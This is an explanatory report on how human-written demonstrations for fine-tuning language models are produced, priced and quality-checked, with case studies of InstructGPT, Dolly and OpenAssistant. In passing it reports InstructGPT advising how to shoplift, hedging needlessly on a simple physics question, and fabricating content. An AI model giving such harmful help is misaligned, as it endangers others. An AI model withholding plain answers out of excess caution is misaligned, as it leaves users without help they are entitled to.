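# Human-written demonstrations for training AI models: what they cost, how vendors and crowds produce them, and how their quality is controlled

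## What a written demonstration is and how it is bought

A demonstration pairs a prompt with an answer that a person wrote to show how a language model should respond. Developers of AI assistants buy demonstrations by the thousand for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the stage of training in which a model learns to reproduce those answers. SFT comes after pretraining, which teaches a model to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection, mostly from the internet. Predicting a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions, as Ouyang, Wu and colleagues point out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models. Demonstrations are the most direct way to teach a model to follow instructions, because they give it good replies to imitate.

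Annotators write the demonstrations. The term covers anyone, paid or volunteer, who writes, ranks or checks training data. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, that early AI assistants relied heavily on annotators' carefully written answers. Much of the human work has since moved to judging models' answers, writing prompts and attempting tasks at the limit of what models can do.

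Meta's report *Llama 2* (2023) prints two demonstrations in full. In one, the annotator asks for a poem to help remember the first ten elements of the periodic table, with a line for each, and then writes the poem, which begins "Hydrogen comes first as element number one." In the other, the annotator asks for a brutal, foul-mouthed roast, and then writes a reply that declines the request with an apology and an offer of constructive feedback instead. Meta classed the poem as a helpfulness demonstration and the refusal as a safety one. The annotator wrote both the prompt and the answer in each case. A buyer can also give annotators real prompts from customers, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT.

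### What fine-tuning does with the answer

Call the prompt x and cut the answer into tokens (words or pieces of words) y_1, y_2 and so on. At each position the model gives a probability to every token that could come next. SFT adjusts the model to reduce this loss:

`L = −Σ log p(y_t | x, y_before_t)`

The sum runs over the tokens of the answer. Each term measures how low a probability the model gave the annotator's next token, given the prompt and the answer so far. A token with a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one at 0.01 adds about 4.6, so training changes the model most where it gave the annotator's token a low probability. Meta set the loss on the prompt's tokens to zero, so the model was trained to write answers but not questions. This masking is still standard. Manning, the publisher of Lambert's book, lists it among the ordinary details of the method.

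The loss has no term for truth or usefulness. In the periodic-table poem, the line for oxygen is a poor memory aid because it states only that air contains more nitrogen, yet training pushes the model towards that line just as it does towards the better ones. Suppose ten annotators answer the same question and three make the same mistake. The model that minimises the loss on those ten answers gives the mistaken answer a probability of 0.3.

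*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), from an earlier OpenAI project, describes the problem with the principle behind this loss, maximum likelihood. Maximum likelihood does not distinguish important errors, such as made-up facts, from trivial ones, such as the choice between two synonyms. It also pushes the model to assign probability to every demonstration, including the bad ones. Another problem appears after training, because the model always continues the annotator's text during SFT but continues its own in use. An early mistake can then lead it to text unlike any demonstration.

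A model learns its annotators' habits as well as their errors. Kohlenberg, Horns and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Predict Usage Options of Product Reviews with LLM-Generated Labels*, had several sources label the same 2,000 customer reviews with short phrases saying what each product was good for, then trained identical small models on each set of labels. Experts found a use in about 30% of the reviews, one commercial vendor in 24% and another in 18%. The models trained on the vendors' labels also predicted fewer uses. On a quality score from 0 to 1, the expert-trained model reached 0.598 and the vendor-trained models 0.296 and 0.179. The experts were the paper's own authors, who also annotated the test set, so the scores favour the expert-trained model. That bias does not obviously explain why the two vendors' results differed so much. Full written answers leave even more room for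 an annotator's habits than these short phrases do.

Standard SFT treats all annotators as equally reliable. The method in *REALM* (Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates each annotator's reliability while the model trains. It treats every label as a mixture of the model's own prediction and a random guess, and gives the guess more weight when the annotator is less reliable. In simulations with pools of three annotators, the method beat ordinary SFT in 152 of 162 set-ups, by 5.0 percentage points on average. Some of these pools had one annotator who was right 90% of the time and two who were right only 10% of the time. But the method needs a fixed list of possible labels to guess from, which a poem doesn't have. For written answers, the buyer still has to find the bad ones before training starts, and that search costs money.

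### Comparisons and rubrics

People can also help train a model by judging answers instead of writing them. In a preference comparison, a person decides which of two or more model answers to the same prompt is best. Meta's annotators wrote a prompt, read two answers from different versions of the model, picked the better one and marked how much better it was, from "significantly" to "negligibly".

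Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such choices to train the assistant. Developers fit a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score r. Its loss on each pair is `−log σ(r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected))`, where σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, so the loss falls as the chosen answer's score rises above the other's. The assistant then generates answers, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring ones more likely. Ouyang and colleagues also penalised the assistant for drifting too far from the SFT model it started as, so their form of RLHF still relies on demonstrations.

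Comparisons are easier to produce than demonstrations because, as Lambert observes, telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. Ranking several answers also yields many comparisons at once. The InstructGPT annotators ranked four to nine answers per prompt, which gives 6 to 36 comparisons. Training on comparisons can also make a model better than the demonstrations it learned from. When Stiennon and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts, people preferred the summaries of a small model trained with human feedback to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger trained only on the reference summaries, the figure was 43%. The posters had written those references themselves for other Reddit readers, so the result is only weak evidence of how a model would compare with trained, paid writers.

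A comparison carries less information than a demonstration, however. The chosen answer may still be wrong, since it only had to be better than the alternatives. Comparisons also become less useful as the model changes, because they work best on answers from the model being trained or a similar one, so Meta collected new ones before each round of training. Demonstrations don't depend on any model's output, so a buyer can order them early and store them for later use.

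A rubric is a written list of criteria for scoring an answer to a particular task. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes the usual method, which is to score the answer on each criterion, multiply each score by that criterion's weight and add the results. A rubric for the periodic-table poem might give three points for naming all ten elements in order, two for keeping each to its own line and one for rhyme. A poem that put two elements on one line but got the rest right would earn four of the six points. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) used such checklists as the reward in reinforcement learning, with language models as the judges. The expert writes the criteria once, and the judge can apply them to every answer the model produces, whereas a demonstration shows one good answer and leaves the model to infer what made it good.

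### Four ways to buy

*Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects* (Tseng, Stent and Maida, 2020), an early guide from the financial data company Bloomberg, divides the buyer's options into crowd, vendors and full-time employees. It draws on a workshop with more than 30 of the company's annotation managers. The guide is more about labelling, such as marking up passages in a document, than about writing answers, but its division also works well for demonstrations. OpenAI's projects add a fourth option, individually hired contractors.

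| | Crowd platform | Vendor | Individually hired contractors | Own staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Written instructions on the platform | Longer guidelines, practice and feedback | Paid training by the buyer | Same guidelines, often with more background knowledge |
| Supervision | Little contact with individuals | Close monitoring, sometimes across time zones | Direct: chat room, calls, regular feedback | Direct, under an annotation lead |
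| Confidentiality | Suits public data | Non-disclosure agreement; some private data | Terms agreed with each person; buyer can keep the work on its own site | The only route for legally restricted data |
| Lead time | Shortest | Time to choose, contract and hire | Time to recruit and screen | Short, if other work can wait |
| Usual pay | Per item | Per item, hourly, or flat rate with quality targets | Hourly | Salary |

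On a crowd platform, the buyer posts small tasks to a large pool of workers. Amazon Mechanical Turk, long the best known, launched in late 2005 and once had more than 500,000 people signed up, according to Kauffman's *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (2026). Kauffman, who worked there full-time, describes the work as typically underpaid. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Participation Agreement* called the site a venue and said it did not control quality or screen workers, so any checking was left to the buyer. The site closed permanently on September 30, 2026, according to its *Closure FAQs* (2026). Other platforms continue, and some have become more like vendors. Prolific offers self-service access to its participants and a managed service that includes quality assurance, according to its page *Get expert human feedback, fast*.

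A vendor recruits, manages and checks the annotators and sells the resulting data. Tseng and colleagues described vendors' workers as relatively low-cost, but that description poorly fits today's expert marketplaces, which match AI developers with lawyers, doctors and programmers. Lambert, describing how preference data is bought, says that buyers must book work in sought-after fields such as mathematics and coding weeks ahead. A smaller contract, at around $500,000, might deliver weekly batches over six weeks, and the buyer can expect to discard more of the early batches while both sides settle what they want. Some data companies delivered what they had promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial action. Buying written answers is less rushed, Lambert adds, but the choice of vendor still matters a lot. *Llama 2* reports that data from different platforms and vendors led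 to markedly different model performance.

OpenAI took on more of the management itself. For its summarisation project, it found people through the freelancing site Upwork and two labelling services, Scale and Lionbridge. It trained them on a shared set of examples and kept those who met minimums for speed and agreement with the researchers. It built its own website for the work instead of using Mechanical Turk. Annotators could ask questions in a shared chat room, come to office hours and sometimes discuss disagreements by video. They agreed with the researchers on 77% of a test set of comparisons, while the researchers agreed with one another on 73%. This is good evidence that close supervision can teach annotators a buyer's standard, at least for judging summaries. InstructGPT used a similar arrangement, with about 40 contractors hired through Upwork and Scale. Vendors supplied some of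 these annotators, so this route differs from the vendor route in who trains and supervises them.

A company's own staff suit complex or private work, and the Bloomberg guide allows only them to handle personally identifiable information. They still need training, and the company pays for their time, even though it may look free to a project without an annotation budget.

How writers are paid affects their writing. According to the guide, payment per item may encourage speed, while a flat rate tied to quality measures may encourage better work. This claim rests on managers' experience, not an experiment, but the incentive is clear. Prolific fixes the reward for each submission however long it takes, so a participant who finishes in half the expected time doubles their hourly earnings. Long instructions add to the incentive to rush, because reading them earns nothing extra, and the guide advises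 keeping them short for crowds. Hourly pay removes the reason to hurry, but the buyer pays for slow work, which may be why OpenAI's minimum covered speed as well as agreement.

### The cost of an answer worth keeping

Buyers need to know the cost per accepted demonstration, which is the total spent on writing, review, fees and set-up divided by the number of demonstrations kept. The prices they see are usually per hour or per item.

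Say the buyer commissions S answers. For each one a writer spends h hours at w dollars an hour, the vendor or platform adds a mark-up m on that pay, and a reviewer spends r hours at v dollars an hour. A share a of the answers passes review. This is the acceptance rate, and it leaves N = aS demonstrations, so the buyer has to commission N/a answers to keep N. Adding a fixed cost F for guidelines, tools and contracts, and dividing by N, gives

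`c = [w·h·(1 + m) + r·v] / a + F/N`

The review cost is inside the brackets with the writing cost because reviewers have to read even the answers they reject. In both invented examples below, the buyer wants 10,000 demonstrations, spends $50,000 on set-up and pays reviewers $60 an hour, with each answer taking ten minutes to review.

| Invented example | Vendor | Crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Writer's pay, w | $30 an hour | $15 an hour |
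| Writing time, h | 30 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Mark-up, m | 50% | 30% |
| Acceptance rate, a | 80% | 40% |
| Writing and mark-up, per answer submitted | $22.50 | $4.88 |
| Writing and mark-up, per answer kept | $28.13 | $12.19 |
| Review, per answer kept | $12.50 | $25.00 |
| Set-up, per answer kept | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| **Cost per accepted demonstration, c** | **$45.63** | **$42.19** |

Writing a submitted answer costs more than four and a half times as much through the vendor as through the crowd, but an accepted demonstration costs only 8% more. To keep 10,000 answers, a buyer must commission 12,500 from the vendor or 25,000 from the crowd. Crowd workers spend half as long on each answer, so the buyer pays for 6,250 hours of writing either way. Using the crowd saves $159,375 on those hours, but reviewing twice as many answers costs an extra $125,000, at a rate of pay that doesn't depend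 on what the writers earn.

The invented 30% mark-up is on the low side for a company. Prolific charges corporate customers a fee of 42.857% of participants' pay, according to its *What is your pricing?*, which would raise the crowd figure to $43.39. Lower pay for writers does little to widen the gap. With the same fee, cutting pay from $15 an hour to $8, Prolific's minimum, would reduce the cost only to $37.14, assuming the acceptance rate stays the same.

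The acceptance rate affects the cost much more. If the crowd's rate matched the vendor's 80%, its demonstrations would cost $23.59 each, about half as much as the vendor's. If the crowd's rate fell below roughly 37%, its demonstrations would cost more than the vendor's. Quicker review also favours the crowd, because it has more answers to review. Cutting review from ten minutes per answer to two would lower the cost per demonstration to $35.63 for the vendor and $22.19 for the crowd. A buyer might speed up review with automatic checks, or with tasks whose answers are easy to verify.

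The saving on review may well be available only to buyers who use a vendor. According to the Bloomberg guide, a crowd is likely to need the same level of checking throughout because its workers come and go, whereas a vendor's steadier team can be checked less as its error rate falls. If review took five minutes for the vendor's work and ten for the crowd's, the vendor would be cheaper, at $39.38 against $42.19.

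The cost also depends on contract terms. The formula assumes the buyer pays for rejected work. Mechanical Turk let requesters reject submissions, and Amazon paid workers for approved ones. On those terms, the crowd's figure would be $34.88, because workers would not be paid for rejected writing but the buyer would still pay for the review. If a vendor replaced rejected answers free of charge, its figure would fall to $40.00.

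If both routes need the same amount of set-up spending, it doesn't change the dollar difference between them, but in a small order it can be much larger than that difference. In an order of 1,000 demonstrations instead of 10,000, set-up adds $50 to the cost of each demonstration, which brings the two routes to $90.63 and $87.19 per demonstration.

The buyer also partly controls the acceptance rate and can raise it at no cost by reviewing more leniently. If the crowd's buyer relaxed the standard until 60% of answers passed, the cost per accepted demonstration would fall from $42.19 to $29.79. But a third of the training set would then be answers that the stricter review would have rejected, and the model would learn from them just as it would from the rest.

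## InstructGPT: demonstrations from about 40 selected contractors

OpenAI made InstructGPT by training GPT-3, its 2020 large language model, first on demonstrations and then on preference comparisons. The models are long out of date, but Ouyang and colleagues described in unusual detail how OpenAI bought this data. About 40 contractors from Upwork and Scale AI wrote the demonstrations, ranked model outputs and carried out the main evaluations. Ouyang and colleagues give no acceptance rate for the finished demonstrations, and their account of quality control is mostly about choosing and briefing the writers.

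### Choosing and briefing the writers

OpenAI's earlier project dealt only with summaries, but InstructGPT had to handle whatever customers asked, including sensitive subjects. The researchers therefore wanted people who would notice harmful text and understand the preferences of different groups. They screened candidates in four ways.

| Criterion | What the candidate did | Soft cut-off |
|---|---|---|
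| Flagging sensitive text | Marked prompts and answers likely to arouse strong negative feelings, which the researchers had also marked | 75% agreement |
| Ranking | Ranked several model answers to a customer's prompt, as the researchers had | 75% agreement |
| Writing | Answered a few sensitive prompts that needed nuance, with each answer scored from 1 to 7 by the researchers | Average of 6 |
| Knowledge of groups | Named the topics and cultural groups for which they could identify sensitive speech | None |

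The researchers used their judgement to make the final choice of contractors from anonymised results. They asked candidates about cultural knowledge because OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group, and they hoped the team as a whole would cover many areas.

These tests were better suited to choosing people to rank answers than to write them. Candidates wrote answers only to sensitive prompts, which made up just 0.9% of the training prompts for demonstrations. None of the tests covered writing a story or explaining code. Meta's annotators for Llama 2 later took stricter tests.

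As in the summarisation project, Ouyang and colleagues trained the contractors they chose, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered questions in a shared chat room. They kept the team small so that they could stay in close contact with contractors who were doing the work full-time. They revised the instructions during the project as they found confusing passages and became clearer about what they wanted to measure.

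The researchers instructed annotators to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when producing training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. When asked how to steal from a grocery store, InstructGPT suggested hiding goods in clothing and bribing an employee. The researchers attributed that answer to having prioritized helpfulness in the training data.

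### What the 12,725 demonstrations contained

The training set for SFT had 12,725 prompts, each with a written answer. Annotators wrote 11,295 of the prompts, and customers supplied the other 1,430. Customers seldom sent instructions to the original GPT-3, so OpenAI needed annotators to write some. It trained a first InstructGPT model on the annotators' prompts and answers and released it in beta in early 2021. Customers then began sending that model the kind of prompts OpenAI needed. OpenAI used only prompts from its Playground, a web page for trying out models, where it warned users that their prompts might become training data.

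Annotators wrote some prompts freely and based others on the uses people had described when applying for access to GPT-3. They also wrote "few-shot" prompts, which contain an instruction followed by several worked examples, and these inflate the count of demonstrations. Suppose an annotator wrote the instruction "Give the sentiment for a tweet", then six tweets and a label for each. OpenAI could turn that work into six demonstrations. Each prompt would include five tweets with their labels, then the remaining tweet, and the model would learn to produce its one-word label. Ouyang and colleagues do not report how many separate instructions lie behind the 11,295 prompts.

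The prompts are long and the answers very short, which fits this explanation. The length figures also include the validation set, which OpenAI held back to check the models during development.

| | Annotators' prompts | Customers' prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations for training | 11,295 | 1,430 |
| Demonstrations for validation | 1,550 | 103 |
| Mean prompt length, in tokens | 437 | 153 |
| Mean answer length, in tokens | 38 | 88 |
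| Median answer length, in tokens | 18 | 39 |
| All answers (count × mean length), in tokens | 488,110 | 134,904 |

The answers total about 623,000 tokens. At roughly three-quarters of an English word per token, that is about 470,000 words, the length of four or five novels. This total may count some answers more than once, since OpenAI sampled different sets of examples for the same instruction. It also leaves out what annotators wrote for the prompts, such as the tweets in the example above. Half the answers to annotators' prompts were no longer than a short sentence. Customers' prompts account for 11% of the demonstrations but 22% of the answer text.

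Careful selection did not prevent every error. Ouyang and colleagues print five of the demonstrations, including one whose prompt asks for signs of good and bad trends in a news report on employment. In the report, weekly jobless claims rose from 866,000 to 870,000, but the annotator wrote 860,000 for the first figure.

### How the trained models performed

In the main test, annotators compared outputs from several models on prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. The models had 1.3 billion, 6 billion or 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). GPT-3 did worst on its own, better with a carefully chosen prefix of examples, better still after SFT on the demonstrations, and best after RLHF. At the largest size, annotators preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time over GPT-3 and 71% of the time over GPT-3 with the prefix. They even preferred the smallest InstructGPT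 model to the largest GPT-3.

InstructGPT also beat the largest SFT model 73% of the time. RLHF clearly helped, but the test does not show that comparisons teach more than demonstrations do. The test prompts came from customers, who had also supplied 80% of the prompts used to train the reward model and all of those used in reinforcement learning, but only 11% of those used for SFT. Some of InstructGPT's advantage may therefore come from the prompts. The SFT model also benefited from comparisons, because OpenAI trained it for 16 passes over the demonstrations and chose the final version using scores from the reward model, which was trained on comparisons. The SFT model's loss on the validation demonstrations stopped improving after one pass, but further training still raised both the reward model's scores and people's ratings.

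OpenAI also compared its demonstrations with two much larger datasets, FLAN and T0, which researchers had built by adding instructions to existing language tasks such as classification and translation. It tuned the largest GPT-3 on about a million examples from each dataset and kept the version from each run that the reward model scored highest. Both versions had trained on 896,000 examples, about 70 times the number of demonstrations. The FLAN version won 30% of comparisons against the SFT model, and the T0 version won 27%.

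Ouyang and colleagues attribute this to what customers wanted. About 57% of their prompts were for open-ended writing and brainstorming, and only about 18% were for classification and question answering. The explanation is plausible, but the test also favoured the SFT model because the team that wrote its demonstrations judged the outputs. The result is good evidence that a small dataset suited to its use can beat a much larger one built for other tasks, but it does not show how a million demonstrations written for OpenAI's customers would have performed.

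Demonstrations alone did less for truthfulness. TruthfulQA is a benchmark of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. By automatic scoring, the largest GPT-3 answered 28% of them truthfully and the SFT model 52%. But the share of answers that were both true and informative rose only from 25% to 27%, so most of the SFT model's extra true answers told the user little. InstructGPT reached 69% on that stricter measure, though automatic scoring overstated the gains from RLHF, according to the paper. In tasks where the answer should use only a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time and GPT-3 41%.

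### What the work cost

Ouyang and colleagues report that this training took little computation compared with pretraining. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, each equal to a day of computing at a million billion operations a second. SFT took 4.9, or about 0.1% as much, and RLHF took 60, or about 1.6%.

Those figures omit the annotators' labour. The preprint states that collecting the data and running the training together cost a fraction of what OpenAI spent on GPT-3, but it gives no sum. The conference version omits this statement. On the conference's checklist, Ouyang and colleagues answered "No" when asked whether they had included the hourly wage and total pay.

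InstructGPT took about 20,000 hours of human feedback, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research*, published later in 2022. Split evenly among 40 people, that is 500 hours each, or about three months of full-time work. Contractors training OpenAI's models started at $15 an hour without benefits, according to a 2023 NBC News report relayed by the Pakistani newspaper The News. One of them, Alexej Savreux, is among the annotators thanked in the InstructGPT paper, though the rate on that project may have been different.

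At $15 an hour, 20,000 hours would cost $300,000 in pay. The 14,378 demonstrations for training and validation must have cost well below $21 each on average at that wage, because $21 assumes that annotators spent all their time on demonstrations, and they also ranked outputs for about 51,000 prompts. Vendor fees and the researchers' time for screening candidates, writing instructions and answering questions would add to the pay. At $50 an hour, the minimum for freelancers on a more recent OpenAI project according to beSpacific's *Inside the OpenAI project where freelancers train ChatGPT*, the same hours would cost $1 million.

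The annotators seem to have been content with the pay. Of the 19 who answered a satisfaction survey, 17 agreed it was fair and two were neutral.

### Whose preferences the model learned

Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their method aligned GPT-3 with "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly the annotators and the researchers, rather than with human values in general. Customers also had some influence, because their prompts determined many of the tasks. For most of the project, OpenAI picked these customers from a waitlist that began with its own employees, so they were not a cross-section of the public either.

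Information about the annotators comes from a voluntary survey that 19 of them answered. The nationality percentages match 18 replies, from four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans and one person from each of seven other countries. About three-quarters of the respondents were under 35, none was 65 or over, and 17 of the 19 had a degree.

A survey this small is easy to overinterpret. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) states that Filipinos and Bangladeshis make up 50% of all OpenAI's crowd workers. If that figure comes from this survey, it is based on eight people from one project. The team could also change a lot between projects. Stiennon and colleagues surveyed 21 of their annotators for the earlier summarisation work and found that the group was more likely to be white and American.

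In *Structured Like a Language Model*, Magee, Arora and Munn (2022) argue that OpenAI passed its researchers' judgements on to contractors by selecting and instructing them, and that the contractors passed those judgements on to the model. The screening supports this view, because two of the four criteria measured agreement with the researchers, who also graded the written answers.

The annotators' instructions also seem to have affected the model's behavior. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that nobody could predict it accurately and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspect the model hedges partly because they told annotators to reward humility about uncertain facts. Lambert lists as an open question whether paid annotators follow such instructions or their own values. In this case they appear to have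 followed the instructions, and the model became more cautious than it needed to be for this question.

To check whether the results depended on the people it had chosen, OpenAI hired a second group from the same vendors, without the screening test, and used none of their work for training. These held-out annotators preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the training annotators did, and agreed with one another slightly more often (77.3% against 72.6%). OpenAI also divided its training annotators into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the preferences of those four groups 72.4% of the time and those of the fifth 69.6% of the time.

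This partly answers Magee and colleagues, since people who had not been picked for agreeing with the researchers still preferred the same model. OpenAI also reported, reassuringly, that customers on average preferred InstructGPT to the pretrained models, although some found it much less creative. But the held-out annotators came from the same labour pool, and GPT-3 was so poor at following instructions that people with very different values could easily have agreed on which model was better. The test provides little evidence about questions on which people's values differ, and Ouyang and colleagues called for more work on those.

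Even within the training team, annotators disagreed on more than a quarter of comparisons. To save money, OpenAI usually had only one person judge each comparison, so it could not tell which ones were disputed and could not easily find annotators whose judgements were unstable. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent annotators from existing data in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, the majority verdict on whether an answer was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. Demonstrations hide disagreement more completely, because the model is trained on one person's answer, with no information about what a colleague would have written.

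Later OpenAI models did reflect some groups' opinions better than others'. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from US opinion polls to nine models. They compared the probability a model gave each option with the share of people who had chosen it, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The original GPT-3 scored 0.773 for conservatives and 0.774 for liberals. Text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had tuned with human feedback, matched both groups less well, scoring 0.683 for conservatives and 0.721 for liberals. The models in the study that were tuned on human feedback leaned towards the views of liberal, educated and wealthy Americans.

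Only three of the 18 annotators who stated a nationality were American, so the annotators are not an obvious explanation for that lean. The researchers' instructions and the customers' prompts could also have contributed, and OpenAI may have used other annotators by then. To separate these causes, someone would have to train the same model on answers from different teams working under the same instructions.

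Ouyang and colleagues suggested giving more weight to annotators from a minority group when a text particularly affects that group, or training models that can adopt the preferences of different groups. Some dataset builders now deliberately recruit people from under-represented groups, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026).

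## Dolly, OpenAssistant and paid crowds: demonstrations from non-specialists

OpenAI tested and trained the people who wrote InstructGPT's demonstrations. In 2023 the software company Databricks asked its own employees to write demonstrations, and the OpenAssistant project asked volunteers on the internet. Researchers at Berkeley and the University of Hong Kong later paid crowd workers for hurried answers and tested a way to repair them. None of the three later projects used a managed vendor, so each needed its own way to attract writers and deal with bad answers.

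### Dolly: a contest among employees

Databricks needed human-written data because businesses could not use its first Dolly model commercially. It had trained the model on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers that Stanford researchers had generated with an OpenAI model, and OpenAI's terms barred people from using its models' output to build competitors. Ali Ghodsi, Databricks' chief executive, told SiliconANGLE (2023) that people asked most about commercial use. To get the data, the company held a contest among its 5,000 employees.

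Mike Conover, an engineer on the project, described the campaign in a Latent Space podcast interview, *Mapping the future of truly Open Models and Training Dolly for $30*. Ghodsi emailed thousands of staff twice a day, urging them to contribute. Employees typed their examples into Google Forms and competed on a leaderboard. They also had an incentive to improve one another's examples, according to Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data* (2023). Conover found people easier to persuade than expected, partly because they wanted their company to have something useful. Databricks released Dolly 2.0 19 days after the original.

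The employees wrote about 15,000 records in eight categories. Seven came from the InstructGPT paper: brainstorming, classification, creative writing, summarization, extracting information from a passage, answering questions about a passage, and answering general questions. The eighth was free-form. Databricks barred generative AI and all websites except Wikipedia, which employees could use for some categories. Halfway through, it let them answer colleagues' questions as well as their own, if they reworded the question and expected to answer it correctly.

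Conover said summaries were the hardest to collect because they take thought, whereas someone can list the people and places in a Wikipedia passage while watching television. His team also noticed that models trained on short answers give short answers, so people have to write full explanations for a model to imitate if it is to explain fully how to build a campfire.

Databricks kept the guidelines short so that more employees would finish the task, and warned users of the dataset that this might have made the answers less consistent. It later fixed some basic errors, removing records in which the answer merely repeated the instruction and stripping out leftover Wikipedia reference marks. Where the answer was identical to the reference passage, it deleted the passage and reclassified the record as a general question.

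Cleanlab, which sells software for finding errors in data, looked for less obvious problems. Its *How to detect bad data in your instruction tuning dataset* reports many answers that were inaccurate according to the passage supplied with the question. Cleanlab's cleaned version, *databricks-dolly-15k-cleaned*, has about 10,800 records, 28% fewer than the original. But Cleanlab removed records automatically, and a low score from its software doesn't prove that an answer is wrong, so 28% is only a rough guide to the error rate. Argilla, another data company, used human reviewers for its *databricks-dolly-15k-curated-en*. They checked the instruction, passage and answer in a record and rewrote whatever needed fixing, which is slower but can save a good question that has a bad answer.

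According to the podcast, the computing to train Dolly cost $30. The employees' time must have cost far more. If each record took 15 minutes and an hour of an employee's time cost the company $100, the 15,000 records would have cost $375,000, or $25 each. If only Cleanlab's 10,800 were worth keeping, each of those would have cost about $35, before any spending on review.

Databricks built Dolly 2.0 by fine-tuning Pythia-12B, an open 12-billion-parameter model, on the employees' records. It acknowledged that Dolly was not state-of-the-art but said it followed instructions surprisingly well, unlike Pythia. The employees' interests also shaped the data. Ghodsi told Tech Brew that they worked in 40 countries but were mostly men at a technology company, with "very few doctors, very few musicians". He thought this mattered less for business uses than for a public chatbot.

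### OpenAssistant: volunteers who reviewed one another

Anyone could contribute to OpenAssistant, and more than 13,500 volunteers did, according to *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023). The dataset has 161,443 messages in 35 languages, including 69,614 written in the role of the assistant. About 5% of all messages are synthetic.

OpenAssistant collected conversations as trees. A tree starts with one volunteer's prompt, and several others each write an answer to it. More volunteers then reply to those answers as the user, and so on. Any path down from the opening prompt is a complete conversation. If a prompt has three answers and each answer has two replies, the tree contains six conversations that start with the same prompt. This structure let volunteers work in small tasks, so one could leave after a single message without spoiling a conversation. It also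 produced several answers to the same prompt, which other volunteers could rank.

Volunteers reviewed the work at each stage. Several people checked each opening prompt before anyone could add replies to it, because the rest of the conversation would depend on it. Others then labeled the replies, marking spam and breaches of the guidelines, such as hate speech or personal information. They also rated qualities such as helpfulness and creativity on a five-point scale. When people ranked the same answers differently, the project combined their rankings with a voting method.

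Contributors earned points for each task, with more for writing an answer than for writing a prompt. Many of the points for an answer came later, and only if other volunteers ranked it highly and did not mark it as spam. A separate "Trollboard" showed moderators which contributors had drawn the most complaints, which helped a few moderators oversee thousands of people. Despite the extra points for answers, volunteers wrote so many prompts that the project chose among them by lottery. Of its 66,497 conversation trees, 52,159 never got beyond the opening prompt and only 10,968 were complete.

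In a sample of 74,781 messages from completed trees, reviewers and moderators had deleted 3,422, or 4.6%. A strict paid reviewer might have rejected more, since volunteers could leave a mediocre answer in the dataset and rank it low. The sample also leaves out unfinished trees. Some deleted messages may have been good, because deleting a message removed every reply below it.

Automatic screening would have missed many of the messages people deleted. Software that detects toxic language gave the deleted messages an average obscenity score of about 2%, compared with 0.6% for those they kept. Kilcher and colleagues suggest that people also deleted messages for factual errors or bad grammar.

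Although there were many volunteers, they were not a varied group. Of the 270 who answered a survey, 89.1% were male, and the median age was 26. The project advertised the survey on its Discord chat server, so active members were probably more likely to reply. A few very active users wrote a large share of the messages, and the leaderboards may have encouraged them. Most messages were in English or Spanish. Spanish was common because well-known figures in Spanish-speaking machine learning had publicized the project. Peer review could do little to correct these imbalances because the volunteers also did the reviewing.

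The models trained on this data had mixed results. In the table, the language score is an average over seven standard tests, the chat rating comes from comparisons between models' answers, and HumanEval tests programming. Higher scores are better throughout.

| Model | Language score | Chat rating | OpenAI Evals | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | – | 1110 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
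| Pythia 12B, before tuning | 60.33 | – | – | – |
| Pythia 12B, after SFT | 60.28 | 997 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Falcon 40B, before tuning | 72.29 | – | – | – |
| Falcon 40B, SFT on top-ranked conversations | 74.04 | 1192 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Falcon 40B, SFT with other datasets added | 74.40 | 1053 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| LLaMA 30B, after SFT | 68.03 | 979 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| LLaMA 30B, after RLHF | 68.51 | 1068 | 0.51 | 0.15 |

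Kilcher and colleagues write that their models consistently outperformed the untuned ones, although Pythia's language score fell very slightly. The Falcon model trained only on top-ranked conversations had a higher chat rating than ChatGPT but scored 0.09 on programming, compared with ChatGPT's 0.72. Training on volunteers' answers seems to have made its chat pleasing without giving it ChatGPT's skills. Adding other datasets improved its programming score but lowered its chat rating.

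RLHF also helped less than it had at OpenAI. It raised LLaMA's chat rating but lowered its programming score. OpenAssistant trained its reward model on rankings of answers written by people, whereas OpenAI's annotators had ranked answers from models. Kilcher and colleagues suspect that this explains at least part of the difference. A reward model trained only on volunteers' mistakes may not detect the mistakes that language models make.

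### Repairing a paid crowd's answers

OpenAssistant's volunteers ranked answers but did not rewrite the poor ones. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) used people's comparisons to replace bad demonstrations with better answers from a model.

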